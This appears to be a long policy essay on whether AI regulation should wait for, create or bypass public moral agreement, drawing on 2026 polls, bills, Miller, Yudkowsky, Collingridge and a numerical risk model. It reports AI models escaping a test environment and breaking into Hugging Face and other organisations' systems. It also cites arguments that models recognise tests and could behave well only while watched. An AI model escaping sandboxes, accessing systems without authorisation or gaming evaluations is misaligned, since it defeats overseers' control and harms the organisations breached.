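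Distrust of AI executives is weak evidence that the public would want them in prison, since people can distrust someone without wanting him locked up. Another Quinnipiac finding counts slightly against the premise. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many may therefore blame the criminal who misuses a model before they blame the company that built it.

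Khanna has also described a milder alternative to criminal punishment, saying in September that anyone whose AI does illegal things should "either face liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). His plan would also require AI companies to carry extensive liability insurance. Making a company pay for harm needs much less moral agreement than imprisoning its staff. At the other extreme, he would make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations. Nearly everyone condemns mass killing, but people might disagree about whether a developer who never intended it should be given the same label as someone who did.

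By Kahan's reasoning, a 20-year maximum is a "hard shove", but prosecutors could seek shorter sentences and judges could impose them. Nobody knows what sentence ordinary Americans would think fair.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. It later acknowledged that they had also got into four other services. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. Sanders's office gave these incidents as reasons for his bill to ban superintelligent AI.

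If they were a focusing event, they seem to have affected politicians more than the public, many of whom were already concerned before the summer. In September, 53 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters called little changed from March. The share who thought AI was moving too fast did not rise either. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71 per cent in a May survey by *The Economist* and YouGov. YouGov found 63 per cent in late July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in October. The drop does not mean that the break-in reassured anyone, since the questions may have differed and many people had probably not heard of it by late July.

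Trust in the companies was falling too. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the proportion with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent.

Interviewing the same people before and after an event is a better way to measure its effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel (2026) could serve as a baseline. The center questioned about 1,300 adults in June and July, most of whom it had also interviewed in the winter, and finished on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure.

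In the YouGov survey, 68 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. If the change is real and not a result of different wording, the parties moved apart during the autumn, when Democrats were calling for emergency laws and Trump was resisting them. A focusing event can divide people once politicians take sides over it.

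The break-ins did give legislators an occasion to act. In September, ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, ExecutiveGov reports. Lieu wanted the House recalled, but the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, refused and told CNN, "We don't need everyone to panic right now."

The break-ins had less influence on the bills' contents. Trahan and Obernolte had published their draft in June. The Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it might not have applied to the break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast, the act covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran had probably written most of their bill before the disclosure, which then drew attention to it.

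### Europe and China

The EU AI Act has required more than American law since 2025. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can have independent experts evaluate a model, and can require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. European law already rests on the first three premises in the table. In 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act, but these were mainly duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so the delays are only weak evidence that Europeans had turned against rules for frontier models.

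It is harder to say whether the European public agreed to those premises first. In a Eurobarometer survey published in early 2025, 84 per cent of EU citizens said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. That is strong support for some kind of regulation, but the question was about workplaces. A worker who wants limits on monitoring software may have no view about recalling a frontier model.

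In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Despite this optimism, China has made companies register public chatbots and pass a security assessment since 2023, so strict control there does not depend on public alarm. China resembles Dicey's example of Russia under Peter the Great.

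### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. An NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is good evidence that people cared about something to do with AI, but very weak evidence that they cared about catastrophic risk, because the question combined AI with data centres.

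Many Americans object to data centres for local reasons, such as the cost of electricity. In a March Gallup poll, seven in ten opposed having one in their area, the Los Angeles Times reported in September. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49 per cent were opposed, 21 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent were neutral. If 45 per cent of voters had cared only about data centres and another 8 per cent only about rogue AI, NBC's result would have been 53 per cent, and a newspaper could have called it a mandate to prevent human extinction. A voter could also have been thinking about a candidate who promised to bring data centres and jobs to the district.

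The new Congress meets in January 2027, and bills that the old one has not passed will lapse. TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive his. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. A bill that Trump vetoed would therefore need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted for it.

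Republicans therefore have a large say in which premises become federal law before 2029. Moran, who sponsored the Kill Switch Act with Lieu, also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, which had more than two dozen members from both parties by December. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January, but he wants Congress to pass the shutdown power before then, in the last weeks of the current Congress.

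## Should AI law wait for moral agreement, help create it, or go ahead without it?

Most Americans want AI regulated, but only about three in ten would stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate them. Some campaigners who think superintelligence could kill everyone want to make building it shameful before anyone tries to ban it, while others want governments to agree on a ban now. Their opponents reply that courts can deal with AI under existing law, or that nobody yet knows enough to write a good statute.

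### Making the work shameful

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urged people who fear AI to say so openly. He had noticed that listeners treat the fear as embarrassing if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and take it more seriously if the speaker talks as though it were sensible and widely shared.

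The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted campaigners to go further. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...*, he asked them to condemn the people who lead, staff, fund and lobby for the companies trying to build human-level AI. He argued that people morally judge other people, and seldom abstract forces such as competition between companies. He thought nobody would take campaigners seriously if they said an industry was endangering everyone's children but would not condemn its staff. He would forgive developers who left and told the public what they had seen.

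Miller thinks moral condemnation has to come before law because a ban on superintelligence would otherwise be hard to enforce. Some developers would have very strong reasons to break it, and he doubts that police officers or soldiers would use force against them unless they already found the ban morally compelling. In an earlier essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, he noted that governments found it fairly easy to ban human cloning once the public saw it as shameful, and that many American states legalised cannabis as the stigma faded. He also expected stigma to slow AI development without any law, by driving away researchers, investors and suppliers.

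The best-supported version of the claim that law needs shared morals is that a law is in danger if the people who must apply it reject its premise. Miller's argument about enforcement is close to this. But a ban enforced mainly by controlling sales of computer chips would depend on manufacturers, customs officers and data-centre inspectors, and it could cut off a company's supply without an arrest. His argument is stronger for prison sentences and military force than for licences and export controls. Human cloning is also an easy example, because very few people wanted to clone anyone.

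A commenter in the same exchange thought that condemning developers now would backfire. When a campaigner calls someone evil, onlookers have to decide which of the two is the villain. If a vegetarian calls a meat-eater evil, onlookers will blame the meat-eater in a country that is 90 per cent vegetarian, but the vegetarian if only 1 per cent is. People also tend to rely on experts to judge unfamiliar dangers, and many AI experts work for the companies that Miller wants to condemn. The commenter therefore wanted campaigners to use their limited credibility to win more supporters, and to aim any condemnation at chief executives.

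Miller answered that the campaign was past that stage. He cited polls suggesting that most people already had serious concerns about AI, and said these people did not know how many others agreed with them. On his account, a moral consensus is missing only because people misjudge what others think. The commenter partly accepted this, but was puzzled that the view seemed to belong to both a tiny minority and a majority.

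Miller may be right, but the polls do not show whether Americans underestimate how many others are worried. The majority who fear AI also do not necessarily think an engineer at OpenAI is evil. If the problem is that people don't realise most others share their worry, publicising that fact would be easier than ostracism and less likely to make enemies.

A law might also reveal a majority that people didn't know existed, which is probably the best reason to use legislation to create moral agreement. If Congress passed a bill almost unanimously, people would learn that the country broadly agreed. But if a narrow vote set off angry protests, people might conclude that it didn't, as the studies of Supreme Court rulings suggest.

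Several people in the thread objected to condemning individuals. One was willing to call a company's goal evil, but thought that calling a person evil ends the conversation and makes it harder for him to change his mind gradually. Another said that someone who wrongly makes such an accusation cannot easily take it back. Miller replied that a decade of friendly conversation had not slowed the companies, and that campaigners should polarise the argument while they still had some influence.

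An OpenAI researcher who works on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, said the tactic would not make him want to talk to the people using it. He compared it to the animal-rights group PETA's methods, which he thought ineffective. His reaction is weak evidence of how students who have not yet chosen a career would respond, and stigma might affect them more. But ostracism could also drive out staff who accept the case for a ban, or make them less willing to report a secret training run.

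Public anger might also focus on the wrong AI systems. A commenter on Miller's essay predicted that outrage would come mainly from the misuse of narrower systems, such as those that take people's jobs or make fake pornography. The commenter did not expect this outrage to lead to measures that were drastic, well targeted and internationally coordinated enough to slow the most dangerous work.

### When AI becomes a moral issue

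The psychologist Michael Inzlicht worries that AI is already becoming too much of a moral issue. He considers it a normal technology, and in introducing a guest post by his student Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, he complained that people hold strong opinions about AI that they sometimes refuse to examine. He and Oldemburgo de Mello had worked with several colleagues on *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which reports two studies of attitudes to four applications of AI. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who opposed it said they would do so even if it proved beneficial.

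The researchers also found that a single underlying attitude best explained people's views of all four applications. These were art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). People whose moral opposition was one standard deviation stronger used AI 42 per cent less, and in some cases the researchers had measured their opposition 573 days earlier. Measuring opposition first makes it less likely that people invented a moral objection to explain why they did not use AI. But some other trait, such as a general dislike of new technology, could have caused both the opposition and the lower use.

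These results suggest that moral opposition to AI can be powerful, as Miller hopes, but may not respond to evidence. Lawmakers who relied on it might find their law hard to relax if AI became safer. Devlin similarly warned that reformers struggle to repeal a moral law without seeming to approve of the conduct it forbids.

However, none of the four applications was superintelligence. A person who says that no benefit could make up for a real chance of human extinction is weighing consequences, even if he sounds as stubborn as someone who would never accept a computer-generated painting.

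Inzlicht thinks people should moralise as little as possible, and that when they do, their judgements should respond to evidence. His student Oldemburgo de Mello is less opposed to moralising. Her post, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), is about critics who withdraw from discussion. In a comment, she said she wanted them to participate fully, and added that companies and policymakers find it easy to ignore critics whose facts are wrong. According to Inzlicht, she accepted in a later essay that a moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asked whether it actually is.

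### Law before agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wants a law against building superintelligence as soon as governments can agree on one. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026 after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he argues for an international ban and against private violence. He argues that, unlike private violence, legal force is predictable and people can avoid it by obeying the law.

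Yudkowsky also argues that only a universal law would work. If the head of one AI company resigned, the owners would replace him, and if one company closed, others would buy its chips. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people at risk, because the remaining researchers would still reach superintelligence, only slightly later. This counts against Miller's strategy as well as violence, since a stigma that drove out a small share of researchers would do little good.

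He proposes gathering the expensive chips that companies use to train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, other countries would destroy it with conventional weapons. He wants governments to announce this policy plainly in advance so that nobody tests it by mistake.

Most people could easily comply with the ban, because breaking it would mean spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips, which they have no plans to do. They could also comply without believing that AI developers are wicked. Yudkowsky assumes that governments' fear of superintelligence would outweigh their reluctance to use force. He compares this with nuclear non-proliferation, on which the United States and the Soviet Union co-operated despite their hostility.

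But governments would need to agree on a disputed factual claim, that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A government that thought the risk was one in a thousand might reasonably refuse to threaten nuclear-armed North Korea over a data centre. Getting the United States and China to agree on the danger could be as hard as getting the public to agree on a moral view.

In a reply on the same forum, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Kuperman asks how such a law would ever pass, and argues that Congress often ignores popular policies when its members do not fear losing their seats. Most Americans have supported legal cannabis since 2013, but it remained illegal under federal law when he wrote. Since 1999, more Americans have favoured ending the embargo on Cuba than keeping it. The federal government did not ban chrysotile asbestos until 2024, although people had long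 known that it caused cancer. Opponents of AI regulation have also promised to spend heavily on elections.

Kuperman therefore wants supporters of AI safety to run their own candidates, and he has argued for a presidential run by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A commenter objected, using hypothetical figures, that lobbying with a 10 per cent chance of getting the leading candidates to accept a treaty is better than a campaign with a 1 per cent chance of electing someone who already supports one. Kuperman answered that people could do both, and that politicians would not listen to the lobbyists until they saw that voters cared.

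His examples are also a problem for anyone who wants to wait for moral agreement, because they suggest that a law may not follow even when most people agree. Public support for a policy matters less to legislators if voters care more about other things.

### Relying on existing law

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that most new technologies do not need new laws. He describes a cycle in which people admire an invention, then fear it, then demand rules. The Catholic Church at first called the printing press a "divine art", but after the Reformation it banned books and required its approval for new ones. The English Crown licensed printers. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot". In 1954, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime and the Senate held hearings, American publishers adopted a strict code to avoid government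 regulation. The code restricted their work for decades.

Dickinson borrows the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term *moral panic* for these episodes, in which newspapers and politicians exaggerate a threat to society's values. If he is right, a sudden moral consensus against a technology may be a reason to distrust a law, because the consensus may be part of the panic. Ronald Dworkin similarly asked legislators to test a public outcry before treating it as morality.

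Dickinson thinks the general law on negligence, contracts, fraud and crime can handle AI. People already accept the morals behind these rules, and judges can apply the rules to new facts one case at a time. New statutes tend to favor the largest companies, which have the most influence on the drafting and can best afford to comply. When Mississippi required social media platforms to check users' ages, for example, the smaller platform Bluesky stopped operating there. Dickinson also expects legislators to guess wrong about where a technology is going, and agencies to be slow to correct the mistake.

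His main historical cases are about print, and critics of novels or comics mostly feared what these would lead readers to think. Steamboat boilers and Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people, and Congress responded with laws that hardly anyone now attributes to panic. Including these cases would support the weaker conclusion that legislators should find out whether a technology causes physical harm before they regulate it. The general law also acts mainly after the damage. A court can order an AI company to compensate someone it has defamed, but no one would be left to sue after human extinction.

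*The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, addresses extinction directly and argues against regulating for it. Its case has four parts:

- Regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, so they would hold back useful work.
- The dangers are neither imminent nor probable.
- Countries that restrained themselves could fall behind rogue states that did not.
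- An international ban would fail because no country can check what researchers are doing in another.

The chapter recommends subsidies for safe kinds of AI instead. Yudkowsky's plan answers part of the last objection, since inspectors would count chips and data centres without judging anyone's research. But counting chips would work less well if researchers learned to build dangerous systems with far fewer of them. The claim that the dangers are not imminent is also harder to defend than it was in 2022, because AI agents have since broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, although those break-ins were far less serious than extinction.

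Another argument for restraint concerns legitimacy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, hold that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This comes close to requiring law to wait for agreement. Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that the principle would rule out a great many existing laws. It would have ruled out both the Factory Act of 1844 and the Embryology Act of 1990. Waldron answers that a fair vote can make a law legitimate even though some reasonable people still reject it.

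Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can put a meaningful number on the risk of extinction. Tokson thinks people can at least estimate how likely each step toward extinction is. The steps are that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, its goals conflict with ours, and it then destroys us. To make these estimates, people can look at areas where machines already beat humans, AI systems that have misbehaved, and what humans have done to other species. He recommends a *maximin* rule, under which a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

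Tokson's rule supports regulation only if the worst outcome of regulating is milder than the worst outcome of doing nothing. Supporters of the Cambridge chapter would say that a dictatorship might build superintelligence first. Both policies could then end in disaster, and the rule would give no reason to prefer either, so a government would still have to compare probabilities.

### The Collingridge dilemma

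The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

In the 1920s, for example, some doctors warned against adding lead to petrol, but they could not show that small amounts in exhaust fumes harmed the public. By the 1970s the evidence was much stronger, but car makers had designed engines for leaded petrol and oil companies had built refineries to produce it. The United States finished removing lead from petrol for road vehicles only in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

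The Cambridge chapter stresses the early half of the dilemma, when regulators cannot yet recognise dangerous research. Yudkowsky and Kuperman describe the beginning of the late half. By April 2026 the stock market valued Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, at about $4.5 trillion, and its shareholders would lose a great deal if governments restricted sales. Moral agreement usually takes longer to form than knowledge of the facts, so a government that waits for agreement is more likely to regulate late.

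Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends dealing with more urgent risks first and preparing for existential ones as companies approach human-level AI. This would give regulators more knowledge, but they would also need to recognise when to act. The paper admits that the AI industry expects human-level systems much sooner than Brookings does.

Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. A temporary pause on training fits this advice better than releasing a superintelligent system, because a government can lift a pause. A pause would still do some harm that nobody could undo, such as the deaths of patients whom a delayed discovery would have saved. Agencies are often slow to change their rules, as Dickinson says, so a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended.

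### What if an early law is repealed?

Invented numbers can show what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. Suppose that without a law there is a 2 per cent chance each year that AI will do irreversible harm, and that a law cuts this to 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that the public will reach moral agreement in five years, and that a law passed then will last. A legislature looking twenty years ahead can wait for agreement, or pass the same law now and risk its repeal after two years.

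If the legislature waits, the country spends five years without the law and fifteen with it. The chance of irreversible harm is 1 − (0.98⁵ × 0.995¹⁵), or 16.2 per cent. If the legislature acts now and the law survives, the chance is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5 per cent. If voters or legislators repeal the law, the chance depends on how long the country then goes without another.

| When the next law starts after a repeal | Years without a law | Chance of harm if the law is repealed | Acting now is safer if |
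|---|---|---|---|
| After year 5, as it would have anyway | 3 | 13.6% | Always |
| After year 10 | 8 | 19.9% | The chance of repeal is below 64% |
| Not within twenty years | 18 | 31.2% | The chance of repeal is below 31% |

Whether AI law should wait for moral agreement, help create it, or go ahead without it depends mainly on how long we assume a failed law would delay the next one. Massachusetts passed a new seat belt law just over seven years after repealing its earlier one, but the United States never brought back national Prohibition.

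The size of the yearly risk makes little difference to the timing. The 64 per cent in the middle row rises to 70 if both risks are five times as large, and falls to 63 if both are a tenth as large. The size of the risk matters much more to whether the law is worth having, because a law that prevents very little harm may not justify its drawbacks. People who think extinction is very unlikely therefore have a good reason to oppose a strict law, but that reason applies just as much after the public agrees.

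In the example so far, the early law is as good as the later one. Suppose instead that legislators know too little at first to write a good law, which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, and that their law cuts the yearly risk only to 1.5 per cent until they improve it after year 5. In the middle row, acting now is then safer only if the chance of repeal is below 29 per cent.

It also assumes that agreement will arrive on time. Congress passed steamboat safety and drug laws only when disasters prompted it to. If the public would not agree about AI until a disaster happened, and the first disaster was irreversible, a legislature that waited would face a 33 per cent chance of harm over the twenty years. Acting now would then be slightly safer than waiting, even if the law were certain to be repealed and no other law followed.

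### A ban until people agree

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for governments to ban the development of superintelligence and keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

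Under the statement's approach, companies would have to wait for consensus, whereas people who say that law must wait usually assume that companies may carry on in the meantime. The statement's supporters can argue that anyone who wants to expose everyone on Earth to a new danger should have to ask first, and that people who never agreed to the danger should not have to prove it exists. Congress similarly shifted the burden of proof for new medicines.

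Drug companies can test a medicine on a few volunteers and then on a few thousand, but if Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligent system might hide its intentions until it was too powerful to stop, no small trial could show that it was safe. Drug law also doesn't require public approval. A regulator can license a vaccine that many people dislike because each person can refuse it, but nobody could refuse to live alongside a superintelligence. That difference is a good argument for asking the public.

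Scientists would also have to agree on what "safely" means. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found that no major framework for AI regulation defines acceptable risk in numbers. They propose that a public authority first set the acceptable chance of failure and the conditions in which the system will operate, and that engineers then test whether the system meets that limit. In aviation, a function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation.

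Separating the two steps shows that the limit is a moral choice which engineers cannot make for everyone else. The testing method is much less useful for superintelligence. It makes small random changes to a system's inputs and estimates how often the system gets the answer wrong. For networks of about 300 artificial neurons, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 per cent. But it treats failures as random, as engineers do with aircraft parts, and does not cover deliberate attacks. Yudkowsky notes that recent AI models can usually tell when someone is testing them, and a system that behaved well only during tests would pass.

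The statement's two conditions could also conflict. Suppose scientists agreed superintelligence was safe, but a third of the public still thought it wrong to build a machine that outperforms people at everything. If their objection, like many in Oldemburgo de Mello's research, did not depend on consequences, further evidence would not persuade them, and the ban could become permanent. The statement does not define strong support. Supporters could reply that people are entitled to refuse such a change for good, but they would then be defending a permanent ban.

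A reversed burden of proof still requires agreement at the start. Legislators have to pass the ban, and officials have to enforce it, before anyone can ask whether the conditions for lifting it have been met.

### How far do earlier laws compare?

Between the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852, officials could count the explosions, study their causes and see which rules had failed. British ministers learned from drink-driving figures in the same way. Each accident was terrible for the victims, but the country survived and could learn from it.

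Lawmakers may not be able to learn from experience how to regulate superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues that engineers normally make new machines safe through repeated failures, and that people may not get unlimited attempts at controlling something much cleverer than they are. A ban would also be hard to judge by its results. If it worked, no disaster would occur, and its opponents could say there had never been any danger. Legislators would have to defend it with arguments and indirect evidence, because they would have no falling casualty count to cite.

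Earlier safety laws also did some good even when they covered only one place. An inspector who enforced the Factory Act in one mill shortened the children's hours there, regardless of what happened in France. American states could adopt workers' compensation one at a time and copy what worked. Yudkowsky would let cities or countries set their own rules for products that might kill people near the customer, but a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere. A country that acted alone might only move AI development abroad.

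Nuclear non-proliferation is a closer comparison, and it did not depend on moral consensus. The treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while most others promised not to acquire any, so the governments did not all agree that having such weapons was wrong. Many joined because they feared a neighbour's bomb or wanted help with nuclear power. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, but non-proliferation has still been useful, because a world with nine nuclear powers is probably safer than one with thirty. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban that failed four times would be much less useful.

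Dickinson's history has similar limits. The rules on printing and comic books did damage, but later generations repealed or abandoned them. A legislature could also recover from an unnecessary AI law this way. But his cases cannot show how cautious a legislature should be about a mistake that nobody could correct.

These differences matter most for superintelligence. Many of the harms that current AI laws address do resemble burst boilers, because they happen repeatedly, affect a limited number of people and leave evidence. After the break-ins of 2026, investigators could examine what the models had done, companies could change their tests, and legislators could assess whether the reporting rules had worked. California can amend its disclosure law after the next incident, and New York can copy the changes.
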